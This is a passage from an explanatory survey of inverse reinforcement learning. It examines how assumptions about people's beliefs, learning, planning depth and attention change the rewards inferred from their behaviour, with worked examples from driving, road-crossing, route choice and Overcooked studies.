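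The results also show that joint learning can fail badly without an assumption about the person. When Shah and colleagues left out the optimal starting point, the jointly trained network earned 2.6% of the maximum for each of the 12 people, which suggests that the inferred rewards had little to do with their behaviour. But when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, this network predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, the best result of any planner, while the exact planner predicted only 25.7%. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every planner's accuracy. Still, a researcher who chose the planner with the best predictions would have chosen a nearly worthless reward.

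Later work has made the network approach look more promising. In 2025, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a network that infers rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, but it too had to learn from tasks with known rewards.

### When the person can't see everything

Someone may know what each action does and still be wrong about the situation they are in. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) infers such beliefs together with rewards. It models the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent never sees the full state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities as it gets evidence, and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward. It may assume the wrong parameters for how the world works, but it reasons correctly from them.

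The program searches for the assumptions, rewards and costs that make the recorded actions most probable. It alternates between using its current estimates to infer what the agent probably believed at each moment and using those beliefs to improve the estimates.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per step and disappears with probability 0.05, but the animal thinks these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. The animal gains a reward of 1 for each piece of food, and loses 0.3 for pressing the button to open a box and 0.2 for each step of travel.

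Suppose the animal empties the first box and waits beside it for two steps. The true probability of food is then 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.27, but the animal estimates it as 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.34. If it ignores the coloured light and thinks only about the next press, it will press the button, because 0.34 is more than the pressing cost of 0.3. On average, it loses 0.03. An observer who assumes that the animal knows the true rates will conclude that the pressing cost is less than 0.27.

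One press can't show whether the animal has a false belief or a low cost of pressing, but a long record can help to separate the two. A low cost makes the animal press more often at both boxes, while overestimating how quickly food returns to one box makes it press more often at that box. It also helps that there are few unknowns: six assumptions about the boxes, three costs and rewards, and the amount of noise in the animal's choices. The value of food is fixed at 1, which sets the scale for everything else.

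Wu and colleagues report that the program recovered both the beliefs and the rewards of simulated agents. The test favoured the program because the agents reasoned exactly as it assumed, and it was given every hint they saw. A real animal might misread the light or think food follows a schedule. The program has no parameter for such mistakes, so it could explain them by inferring the wrong costs.

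### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists who estimate dynamic discrete choice models have the same difficulty. According to Rawat and Rust, they usually deal with it by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The researcher can then estimate the probabilities from the data and use them as those beliefs.

This assumption alone doesn't determine the reward. Economists often add an anchor, an action whose reward they know in every state. If they also know the discount factor, there are as many unknown rewards as free choice probabilities, and the behaviour determines a single reward. But Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor can give the wrong reward even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

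The robot arm shows what happens when the program no longer assumes correct beliefs. Let q be the probability that the person gives to the left button reaching the left cup, and let d be how much more they value that cup. The right button has the opposite probabilities. With β = 1, pressing the left button 73% of the time implies that

(2q − 1) × d = 1

If q is 1, then d is 1. If q is 0.75, the person doubts the controls, and d must be 2 to produce the same choices. If q is 0, d is −1 and the person prefers the right cup. A program that allows every value of q can't determine which cup the person wants, and more observations of the same choice won't help. If the researcher has good reason to think that q is at least 0.75, d must be between 1 and 2. This modest restriction on beliefs is enough to recover the direction of the preference and its approximate size.

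A researcher who knows d can also use the equation to calculate q, just as Reddy and colleagues estimate beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that uses the same logic. In it, Anderson and colleagues assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing is worth 0, and estimate how the server thinks the direction of a serve affects the chance of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why professionals serve suboptimally.

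This example is important because it involves experienced people with a strong reason to do well. But the estimated beliefs are only as reliable as the assumed reward. If a player avoids a certain serve because it hurts their shoulder, the model will represent them as underestimating how often that serve wins.

Some newer IRL methods are "model-free", meaning that they use the recorded next states directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the person expected to happen.

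One of their examples is a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. The option to stop reading is the anchor, with a reward of 0. Suppose a reader continues 73% of the time. With β = 1, this means that reading the next chapter has a total value of 1, which includes the value of the chapters after it. If those later chapters turn out to have a discounted value of 0.5, the program infers that the next chapter itself is worth 0.5. But if the reader expected them to have a discounted value of 1.5, the next chapter is worth −0.5 to the reader, who doesn't enjoy it and reads on in the hope of something better. A publisher who relied on the first estimate would keep producing chapters that readers dislike.

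Rawat and Rust also mention a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward up to a constant. This method can fail when the person has false beliefs. Suppose a technician corrects the wiring of the robot arm without telling the person, who keeps pressing the left button 73% of the time. A program that assumes correct beliefs will infer a preference for the right cup before the change and for the left cup afterwards. We can tell from the contradiction that the person was wrong about the wiring at least once, but not when, so we still don't know which cup they prefer.

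These examples show how far the inferred reward could move in principle. Rawat and Rust's survey doesn't show how far rewards usually move, because it gives no before-and-after comparison of rewards estimated from real data. It also notes that there has been relatively little work on distinguishing people who can't optimise from people with irrational beliefs.

### People who are still learning

Rational expectations assume that a person's beliefs are already correct, and Reddy and colleagues' method assumes that they don't change. Both assumptions may fail for someone new to a task. In 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examined what a program can infer from such a person. One of its examples is a film service whose user is still finding out which genres they like.

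The paper uses two models of a learner. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, approaches zero. A simple example proves the earlier result that a program can generally identify only this learner's preferred action. Someone who always chooses A is a no-regret learner whether A is the only good option or all the options are equally good, so the program can't tell the two cases apart from their behaviour.

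Knowing the learner's preferred action is enough for some purposes. A program can predict that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and a robot acts on each prediction, its total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. But these predictions don't identify which action to choose if the preferred one becomes unavailable.

The other model describes a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula from their own estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true ones. The paper proves that a simple method works for this learner. The program takes the logarithm of how frequently the person has chosen each option and divides it by β. Its error comes from the limited number of choices it has seen and from the mistakes in the learner's own estimates. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the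 program's average error shrinks toward zero.

The error may shrink slowly, because the program keeps counting the early choices. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B, and β = 1. The person knows nothing about the rewards for the first 100 choices and picks A half the time, then learns them and picks A 73% of the time. After 200 choices, the person has picked A 61.5% of the time overall, so the program infers a difference of 0.47. After 1,000 choices, the overall frequency is 70.7% and the inferred difference is 0.88. A program that discarded the first 100 choices would infer a difference of about 1 in both cases, which supports Giles and Chan's advice to let people practise before recording them.

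The guarantee is weak for options that people rarely choose. The error bound is divided by the smallest choice probability, so if the least-chosen option is picked 1% of the time, the bound is multiplied by 100. The bound doesn't apply until the person has tried every option.

In tasks with several states, the paper's guarantee covers action values, which combine the immediate reward with the reward the person can expect afterwards. It also assumes that the program is given the sum of the action values in each state. To recover the immediate reward alone, the program must still subtract the expected later reward, which requires the transition probabilities.

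The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so how well the method works on human learners is unknown. Its central assumption is that the learner's estimates eventually become correct, but practice doesn't always correct them. The Lunar Lander players had practised, and their actions still suited a slower game. If a learner's estimates settle on the wrong values, the program's will settle on the same ones, however long it observes the learner.

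## What changes in driving and road-crossing studies when the human model is replaced?

Kim and colleagues fitted a model of limited planning to players of two road games. It predicted people's actions much better than a model with unlimited planning, but replacing one model with the other changed the inferred reward only slightly more than training the same program twice does.

Three other studies changed different assumptions about drivers. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues varied how far along a route a driver is assumed to weigh alternatives (*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, 2023). Tian, Tomizuka and Sun inferred how deeply drivers reason about one another (*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, 2021). Banerjee and colleagues, whose example of a simulated driver overlooking ice appears in an earlier section,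 also tried to work out what a driver pays attention to.

| Study | What the new model changes | Whose behaviour | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Planning depth varies with the situation | 52 players of a road-crossing game and 47 of a highway game | Prediction, and agreement between inferred rewards |
| Barnes and colleagues | Drivers weigh up alternatives for a limited distance | 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing | Prediction of routes |
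| Tian and colleagues | Drivers differ in how deeply they reason about others | Simulated agents and recorded traffic | Prediction, on the recorded traffic |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Drivers notice only some objects | Simulated drivers | Recovery of the bias, with the reward given |

Without a known true reward, the tests on real people could not measure reward error, or driving performance by the person's own reward.

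### Planning depth in two road games

In Kim and colleagues' crossing data, each person steered a pedestrian through traffic 85 to 146 times. In the highway data, which came from an earlier study, each person drove along a three-lane road 44 to 168 times and scored more for going faster. Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. For testing, they held out 8 of the 40 street maps that all the pedestrians shared and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios that all the drivers shared.

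Their baseline was adversarial IRL, in which a policy plays the game and a classifier tries to tell its actions from the person's. Leaving shaping aside, the classifier's estimate that an action came from the person is

D(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) / (exp(r(s, a)) + π(a | s))

If the policy takes an action 20% of the time and exp(r) for that action is 0.6, the classifier gives a 75% chance that the action came from the person. The program adjusts r to make these estimates more accurate, trains the policy to earn the new reward, and repeats. Actions that the person takes more often than the policy does tend to gain reward.

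The standard version trains its policy on rewards all the way to the end of the episode. Kim and colleagues' version, State-Conditional Adversarial IRL (SC-AIRL), works as follows:

1. It trains four policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the rewards it receives over a different number of steps, called its depth. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing game, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway.
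2. It gives each policy a critic, which is a network that estimates the value of everything after those steps.
3. Once the reward and the policies have settled, it freezes them and fits a router, which assigns a weight p(h | s) to each depth h in each state s.

The predicted behaviour is a weighted average of the four policies:

π_mix(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb. The pedestrian steps forward with probability 0.2 under the 2-step policy and 0.9 under the 10-step policy. If the router gives these policies weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the overall probability of stepping forward is 0.41.

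SC-AIRL also drops the shaping term that standard adversarial IRL adds to its reward. Shaping cancels out over a whole task but not over a few steps, so keeping it would make the shared reward mean different things at different depths. In the three-state example from the second section, someone who added up only one step would count the bonus of 4.5 for reaching the midpoint but not the penalty that cancels it.

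"Depth" has a weaker meaning here than in Chan and colleagues' simulations, where a person with a short horizon ignored everything beyond it. In SC-AIRL, the critic still accounts for later rewards. Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were exact, every depth would give the same training signal on average. Depth matters because the critics learn from limited experience and make errors. In practice, the policies behaved differently, with the 12-step policy crashing in about 87% of its highway runs and the 24-step policy in about 78%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred depth is only a proxy for how far ahead a person plans.

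### How much prediction improved

Accuracy in the table below is the share of withheld moments at which the person took the model's most probable action. Log loss works as before, but uses the probability the model gave to the person's action.

| Model | Crossing accuracy | Crossing log loss | Highway accuracy | Highway log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.42 |
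| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 2.11 | 0.654 | 2.68 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 1.66 | 0.675 | 1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 1.58 | 0.718 | 1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.95 | 0.794 | 0.62 |

SC-AIRL had a lower log loss than standard adversarial IRL for every participant in both games, but limiting the depth produced only part of the gain. A single fixed depth accounted for 0.061 of the 0.098 gain in accuracy on the crossing task, and 0.025 of the 0.089 gain on the highway. These figures are rough because Kim and colleagues took the single-depth policy from the trained SC-AIRL model, and a model trained with one depth from the start might do better or worse.

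Another part of the gain came from averaging several policies. In one highway training run, standard adversarial IRL had an accuracy of 0.624 and the 12-step policy 0.651. An equal mixture of all four policies reached 0.688 without using any information about when people plan further ahead. The router raised this to 0.720. About two-thirds of the improvement over standard adversarial IRL therefore didn't depend on matching planning depth to the situation.

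The router also has an advantage over the standard method because the program fits it directly to the person's actions, as in behaviour cloning. On the highway, the router has 1,572 parameters, almost as many as the whole behaviour-cloning network, which has 1,605. Some of SC-AIRL's improvement may therefore come from copying people more directly rather than from a better account of how they plan. The version that fixes the mixture within each episode is a useful control because it has the same policies and number of parameters. SC-AIRL was more accurate than this version by 0.030 on the crossing task and 0.043 on the highway.

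Behaviour cloning predicted best, or joint best, although it has no reward function. Its accuracy fell more than that of the IRL methods between the training maps and the withheld maps, but it was still more accurate than they were on the withheld maps.

Its highway accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy there mostly reflects how often a model predicts inaction. Participants did nothing at 79.4% of the withheld moments, so always predicting "do nothing" would also have scored 0.794, higher than every IRL method in the table. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision got the same score.

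SC-AIRL also does poorly on log loss. It scored 1.58 and 1.51, only slightly better than the 1.61 (ln 5) that a model would score by giving each of the five actions the same probability. Its most probable action is usually right, so a loss this high means it must sometimes give almost no probability to what people actually do. The time-to-collision rule had a lower log loss in both games, at 1.17 and 0.67.

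Kim and colleagues also let the fitted policies play the games. Pedestrians controlled by standard adversarial IRL did nothing less often than people did, by 15.5 percentage points on average, and SC-AIRL reduced this gap to 4.9 points. SC-AIRL also brought the rate of successful crossings closer to the human rate. People reached the other side in 52% of the withheld episodes, compared with about 79% for the standard policy and 60% for SC-AIRL. On the highway, the two methods matched people's crash rates about equally well, with an average gap between a person's rate and the policy's of 0.163 for the standard method and 0.170 for SC-AIRL.

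These comparisons measure how closely the policies imitate people, which can conflict with good performance. The standard policy would be the better choice for getting across the road, because it succeeds more often than the people it learned from. Neither policy's success rate depends on the inferred reward alone, because training added part of the game's own scoring to that reward, including a bonus for crossing quickly and a penalty for collisions.

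### How far the reward moved

Kim and colleagues compared the two methods' rewards by calculating their correlation across all five actions in the states each person had visited in training. They also measured how similar a method's rewards were when it was trained again from a different random start.

| Rewards compared | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AIRL and standard adversarial IRL | 0.75 | 0.86 |
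| Two training runs of SC-AIRL | 0.80 | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Two training runs of standard adversarial IRL | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.83 |

On the highway, replacing the human model changed the reward about as much as retraining did. On the crossing task, the difference was small but systematic. SC-AIRL and the standard method agreed less with each other than SC-AIRL agreed with itself for 46 of the 52 people, and less than the standard method agreed with itself for all 52.

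Some of the crossing difference may come from the shaping term rather than planning depth, because that term can affect the reward the program learns alongside it. When Kim and colleagues removed the term from the standard method, the method's agreement with SC-AIRL rose from 0.754 to 0.778 in the training run they compared.

Changing the depths themselves gave a similar result. In crossing experiments that used every episode for training, Kim and colleagues replaced the depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. This improved prediction, lowering the log loss by 0.135. The rewards from the two versions had a median correlation of 0.85, so the reward was about as stable as it is under retraining.

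Researchers who want to predict these players' next actions therefore have good reason to replace full-horizon planning, but the replacement made much less difference to what the players appear to value. That small difference is reassuring only if the original reward was accurate. The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that it was, because both learned from the same actions, used the same kind of small reward network and received the same extra scoring during training. Chan and colleagues could check their simulated merging drivers against a known reward, but Kim and colleagues treat the inferred reward as a description of a person's behaviour in one environment, not as the truth about what the person wants.

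Two methods can also recommend different options when their rewards have a correlation of about 0.75. For example, if one method gives three options rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and another gives them 3.2, 4 and 0, the correlation is 0.76, but the first method favors the first option and the second method favors the second. Even two runs of SC-AIRL with the same human model but different random starts have a correlation of only 0.80, which means that their rewards share 64% of their variance. The random start therefore has a large effect on the reward. The correlations also cover only places where people went, and a robot could go elsewhere.

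One result suggests that the programs learned more than which actions people took most often. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the pedestrian was on the road and how close the nearest car was. Both methods gave moving forward a higher reward than waiting in all ten, although people waited more often than they moved forward in six. The higher reward is plausible because moving forward earns points in the game, while waiting helps only through what it makes possible later. However, this is a weak check on the learned reward because it compares only two actions.

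The inferred planning depth was less stable than the reward. Kim and colleagues measured how much each person's depth changed near other cars. On the highway, these measurements had an average correlation of only 0.20 between training runs. In the crossing game, the correlation was 0.75 between the two runs they compared. More impulsive people tended to shift towards deeper planning near cars on the highway but towards shallower planning in the crossing game, though the crossing-game trend was not significant. Using these depths to measure how a particular person plans would be risky.

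### Route choice in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with a road network of 200 million states and two weeks of trips by cars and two-wheelers such as mopeds. They chose one number, H, for everyone, whereas Kim and colleagues' model varies the depth from state to state.

H controls how many steps of a route the driver is assumed to treat probabilistically. The program first sets v₀(s) to the reward of the best route from road segment s to the destination. It then repeats this update H times:

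v_h(s) = log Σ_a exp(r(s, a) + v_(h−1)(s′))

Here s′ is the road segment that follows action a. During training, the program uses the resulting probabilities for the first H steps and assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. A driver with a low H still cares about reaching the destination quickly, so H doesn't represent myopia.

This scheme connects several human models from the first section. H = 0 gives a driver who always takes the best route, H = 1 gives the action-level Boltzmann model, and an unlimited H gives Ziebart and colleagues' route-level model. In the earlier example, two of three equally good routes share their first road. If those two split at the second junction, a driver with H = 1 takes the shared road half the time, because only the best continuation counts. A driver with H = 2 or more takes it two-thirds of the time, because it leads to two good routes.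 If the split came after the tenth junction, the extra route would not count even with H = 10.

Barnes and colleagues first compared the human models in nine metropolitan areas. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. The simple reward in the table is a weighted sum of road features. The last two columns show each human model's result with the reward model that worked best for it. The candidates included reward models with a separate value for every road segment.

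| Assumed driver | Cars, simple reward | Cars, best reward model | Two-wheelers, best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route (H = 0) | 42.4% | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Action-level Boltzmann (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Route-level Boltzmann (unlimited H) | 45.2% | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Limited H | 45.5% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Allowing for mistakes made a clear difference, but their exact form mattered very little. The limited-H model beat the next-best one by only 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call these gains statistically significant, but neither meets the usual threshold of 0.05. They argue that their test is conservative because all the models were tested on the same trips. With each of the noisy driver models, the richer reward models raised accuracy for cars by almost 5 points, about twenty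 times as much as the choice of H did.

Most of the 16 to 24% improvement mentioned in the first section is therefore not evidence for a better model of human rationality. The figure is the final system's gain over a hand-tuned one that added penalties for things like U-turns to the travel time. Exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars worldwide, a relative increase of about 16%, and from 44.8% to 55.6% for two-wheelers in the nine areas, an increase of about 24%.

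A better argument for the limited horizon is speed, since H = 10 trained 70% faster than the standard route-level model and also gave the most accurate routes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that a limited horizon may also be more realistic, because people might consider many alternatives nearby and approximate the rest of the trip. Their data are compatible with this idea but hardly test it, since the difference in accuracy was small and they compared only a few values of H.

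Their test has one advantage over Kim and colleagues' test for studying rewards, because the program predicts the route with the highest inferred reward and no longer uses the model of human mistakes. The accuracy figures therefore reflect how well the inferred reward ranks the driver's route above the alternatives. The three noisy models must have produced rewards that did this about equally well, although the rewards may have differed in other ways.

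This still tests how well the reward predicts people's trips. Barnes and colleagues collected the trips from people using the app's active navigation mode, so many drivers were presumably following routes that Google had suggested. A reward that matches their trips may partly describe the old navigation system. Barnes and colleagues warn that some inferred rewards will not reflect what users want, even after the data is carefully cleaned.

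One of their examples shows that errors in the program's map can distort the reward, as the person's mistaken beliefs did in the previous section. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was never closed, but the map listed the road as private. Because drivers used it anyway, the program gave that segment a large positive reward. The drivers had no special liking for the road and simply knew it was open. That reward improves routes in Nottingham, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of drivers' preferences.

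Rewards fitted in one region also predicted routes less well in others. This could mean that people in different places have different preferences, or that the rewards reflected local conditions missing from the map. The distinction matters for a new city, because a program could reuse people's preferences there but not its corrections for gaps in another region's map.

Changing the reward can improve one measure of prediction and worsen another. Using the action-level Boltzmann model, Barnes and colleagues replaced the simple reward with one that had a separate value for each road segment. Exact matches rose from 45.2% to 49.0%, but the log loss worsened from 3.9 to 26.8. With the new reward, the model predicted the right route more often but gave far too little probability to the other routes people took. Exact matches matter more for a navigation app that recommends one route, but the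 worse log loss could be dangerous for a self-driving car that has to prepare for whatever another driver might do.

### What drivers expect of other drivers

Route models treat traffic as part of the environment, but a driver at a junction has to predict what other people will do. A wrong assumption about the driver's predictions can distort the inferred reward in the same way as a wrong assumption about the controls of a robot arm.

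Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap. For driver A, going first is worth t, a collision subtracts 10, and waiting is worth 0. If A thinks the other driver will give way with probability q, the value of going is t − 10(1 − q). If A goes 73% of the time and β = 1, this value must be 1. Then t is 2 if A is 90% sure the other driver will give way, but 6 if A thinks the chance is only 50%. The same driving could come from someone who is confident that others will give way or from someone who is less confident but in a greater hurry.

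Tian and colleagues describe two common ways to fill this gap. Equilibrium models assume that all drivers reason about one another without limit. Leader–follower models assign the roles in advance and infer each driver's reward separately, as if that driver knew the path the other car would take. Tian and colleagues object that people rarely reason without limit, and that the inferred reward can be wrong when recorded driving doesn't fit the assigned roles.

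Their alternative gives each driver a level of reasoning. A level-0 driver is short-sighted. A level-1 driver responds as if everyone else were at level 0, a level-2 driver responds as if everyone else were at level 1, and so on. Drivers above level 0 choose by the Boltzmann formula and assume that others have the same β as they do.

The program infers the level as it watches. It starts with equal probability on each level and updates after every action:

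P(level k | actions so far) ∝ P(latest action | level k, reward) × P(level k | earlier actions)

Suppose a driver who must be either level 1 or level 2 edges forward. If a level-1 driver would do this 20% of the time and a level-2 driver 60% of the time, the probability of level 2 rises from 50% to 75%. A second action with the same probabilities raises it to 90%. The probability of each action depends on the reward, so the program alternates between estimating the levels and improving the reward estimates.

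The method could still confuse a driver's expectations with their preferences. In the narrow-gap example, one kind of encounter can't determine both q and t, but behaviour in other situations can help. If the other car were absent, A would go 88% of the time when t is 2 and 99.8% of the time when t is 6, whatever A believes about other drivers. A recording of both empty and busy roads is therefore much more informative than one of conflicts alone.

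Tian and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents, in games with and without opposed interests. They then applied it to recorded traffic and compared it with the leader–follower approach. They report that inferring the levels produced rewards that better explained and reproduced the drivers' behaviour. This is evidence of better prediction, but with real drivers the improvement could come from more accurate rewards, more accurate levels or the extra freedom to choose a different level for each recording.

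The model also keeps each driver's level constant throughout a recording, a limitation that Kim and colleagues point out. A driver who watches a merging car closely may stop thinking about it a few seconds later. Kim and colleagues' router allows this kind of change in planning depth but not in reasoning about others.

### What drivers notice

Banerjee and colleagues instead took the driver's reward as given and inferred what the driver tends to notice or overlook. Reddy and colleagues similarly used tasks with known goals to estimate people's beliefs.

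In their model, a driver chooses a set of objects C to keep in mind before setting off, then plans as though nothing else were on the road. The probability of choosing C is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C))

V(C) is the reward the driver can actually expect from this simplified plan, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents mental effort. The bias makes the driver more or less likely to notice some kinds of object for reasons other than their importance. For example, someone who learned to drive in a warm place may be biased against noticing ice.

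The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three biases and recorded 125 trips by each over 25 road layouts. The program inferred the drivers' tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than their tendency to ignore parked cars.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an object lies directly in the driver's path, and a driver who notices it can avoid it without losing any extra points. Hitting a cone loses 10 points and keeping it in mind loses 1, so noticing it is better by 9. With no bias, the driver almost always notices the cone. With a bias of −10, they notice it only 27% of the time, so the bias shows up in their driving. Hitting a parked car loses 100 points and ends the trip, so the driver also misses the 100 points for reaching the goal. Noticing the car is therefore better by 199. The driver will avoid it almost every time whether the bias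 is 0, −10 or −100, so researchers could not tell these biases apart however many trips they observed on that road.

Biases that never affect behaviour do no harm to a program that only has to predict the driver. But a program that has to predict what will happen on a different road may need to account for them, because a bias that has no effect when the danger is obvious might matter when the car is partly out of the way and noticing it helps only a little. To estimate such a bias, the researcher needs recordings from roads where overlooking the car makes the outcome slightly but noticeably worse.

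Banerjee and colleagues then tested the method in a realistic driving simulator, using real roads and traffic recorded in the Waymo Open Dataset. The drivers whose attention they inferred were artificial agents. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the method can work in complex traffic, but it doesn't show whether real drivers' attention follows the model. Applying the method to real drivers would also require trips with an assigned goal, because the method requires a known reward.

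## Does a more accurate human model make a robot a better partner?

The driving and road-crossing studies measured how well a model predicts people, but not whether it helps a robot work with them. Other researchers have tested this in shared tasks, where they can score the person and robot as a team. In a cooking game and a cup-stacking task, robots with more accurate human models were generally better partners, but in a house-building game, the model that best predicted people's next actions did not produce the best assistant.

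The robots in the cooking and cup-stacking studies knew the reward, so those studies measured prediction and team performance but not reward error.

### A commuter with a habit

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A program given the reward and based on ordinary Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because it treats each day's choice as independent.

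Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) applies the exponential to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total discounted reward that a person following policy π can expect. Because the person keeps to one policy, each action is evidence about which one it is. To predict the next action, the program averages over policies, weighting each by its probability given the person's past actions:

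P(a_t | past) = ∫ π(a_t | s_t) P(π | past) dπ

A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are two routes, A with a reward of 0 per day and B with a reward of 1, and β = 1. Only three policies are available: always take A, always take B, or toss a coin each morning. If J is the average reward per day, the policies score 0, 1 and 0.5.

| | At the start | After one day on A | After four days on A |
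|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 19% | 55% | 91% |
| Always B | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 31% | 45% | 9% |
| Predicted chance of A the next day | 34% | 77% | 95% |

Ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicts A with a probability of 27% every day, however often the commuter takes it.

### Computing and updating the distribution

Real tasks have infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the BPD with a neural network. The network takes the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and returns the probability of each action. Each value of z gives a different policy, so they can draw a policy by drawing z at random.

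They train the network to maximise the average of

β J(π) − d(π)

The first term favours policies that earn a high reward. Alone, it would make every z produce the same optimal policy. The second term prevents this using another network, which learns to distinguish these policies from a base distribution of policies drawn without regard to reward. The average of d measures how much the two distributions differ, so subtracting it keeps the policies varied.

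The parameter α controls how decisive the policies in the base distribution are. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly used α = 0.2, which favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Their predictions of real players were less accurate with α = 1 in every kitchen they tested. This supports their assumption that people are consistent, although they compared only two values.

They tried two ways of updating the BPD as a person acts. One approximates the probability of each z with a separate bell curve for each of its numbers. The other samples 50,000 policies, records a game with each, and trains a transformer, a network suited to sequences, to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This avoids calculating the probability of each z. The transformer predicted people's actions better, probably because the bell curves can't represent two quite different policies that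 both fit the person's behaviour.

Neither method needs recordings of people, but both need the reward.

In a simple test, simulated people walked around an obstacle to pick apples and carry them back. Some always went around the same side, and others chose a side at random on each trip. The BPD predicted all of them better than Boltzmann rationality did, even those who chose at random, because the simulated people never turned back halfway and the Boltzmann model allowed for it at every step. Some of the BPD's advantage therefore came from modelling purposeful walking rather than a preferred side.

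### Predicting real cooks

For a harder test, Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of people playing Overcooked in pairs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues had built a simplified version of the game and collected the recordings for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Laidlaw and Dragan used three of the kitchens: Cramped Room, where the cooks easily collide; Coordination Ring, where they must move around a loop without blocking each other; and Forced Coordination, where neither can serve a soup alone.

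Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The BPD did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which was trained on many recordings of other people. The BPD used no recordings in advance and adapted to each player during a game of about three minutes. One player, for example, repeated the same poor move in a state they reached several times. The BPD learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different one.

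The result is weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality than it seems. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model can score well by predicting inaction. Laidlaw and Dragan found that a distribution over random policies, with no reward at all, predicted about as well as the BPD and behaviour cloning. When they excluded the "stay" actions, this random baseline did badly and Boltzmann rationality improved, though it remained worse than the BPD. They also set β to 10 because noisier simulated cooks scored almost nothing, rather than fitting it to the players. Fitting β might have improved the Boltzmann predictions, but no value of β would let the model learn a player's habits.

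### Training partners for simulated cooks

Laidlaw and Dragan next trained robot partners using each human model. In every practice game, a robot played with a simulated cook drawn from the model and learned to raise the team's score. The researchers then tested the robots with another simulated cook, cloned from human recordings not used in training.

The human models ranked in broadly the same order by team score as by prediction accuracy. Partners trained with Boltzmann-rational cooks tended to do poorly. Those trained with the BPD did consistently better in all three kitchens, and came close to partners trained with a cloned human. The test may have understated the BPD's value, because its simulated cook was also a clone and so probably resembled the one the clone-trained partners had practised with.

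However, better prediction may not explain the better teamwork. The BPD predicts well because it learns a person's habits from their earlier actions. A robot must remember those actions to use this information, but robots with memory scored about the same as robots without it. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that the robots with memory may have been harder to train. Even so, the robots without memory must have benefited from something else, most likely practising with many different cooks who were all fairly competent.

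In another experiment, they reduced z from 1,000 random numbers to 100, which limited the variety of policies. The transformer predicted real players as well as before, but the robot partners got worse.

### Partners for real cooks

Simulated cooks can't learn to work around a bad partner, and real people can. Carroll and colleagues tested robots with both in 2019.

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of training. In self-play, a robot practises with a copy of itself. In population-based training, it practises with a small group of other robots. In the third kind, it practises with a network trained to imitate recorded human play. The first two work well for competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the robot, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake can ruin the robot's plan. They give the example of a robot that chooses an option worth 8 if its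 partner responds well but only 1 if the partner doesn't.

The robots trained without human data scored very well with each other. When paired with a simulated human, they struggled to match even a robot that copied human play, while the robot trained with a cloned model of a human did much better.

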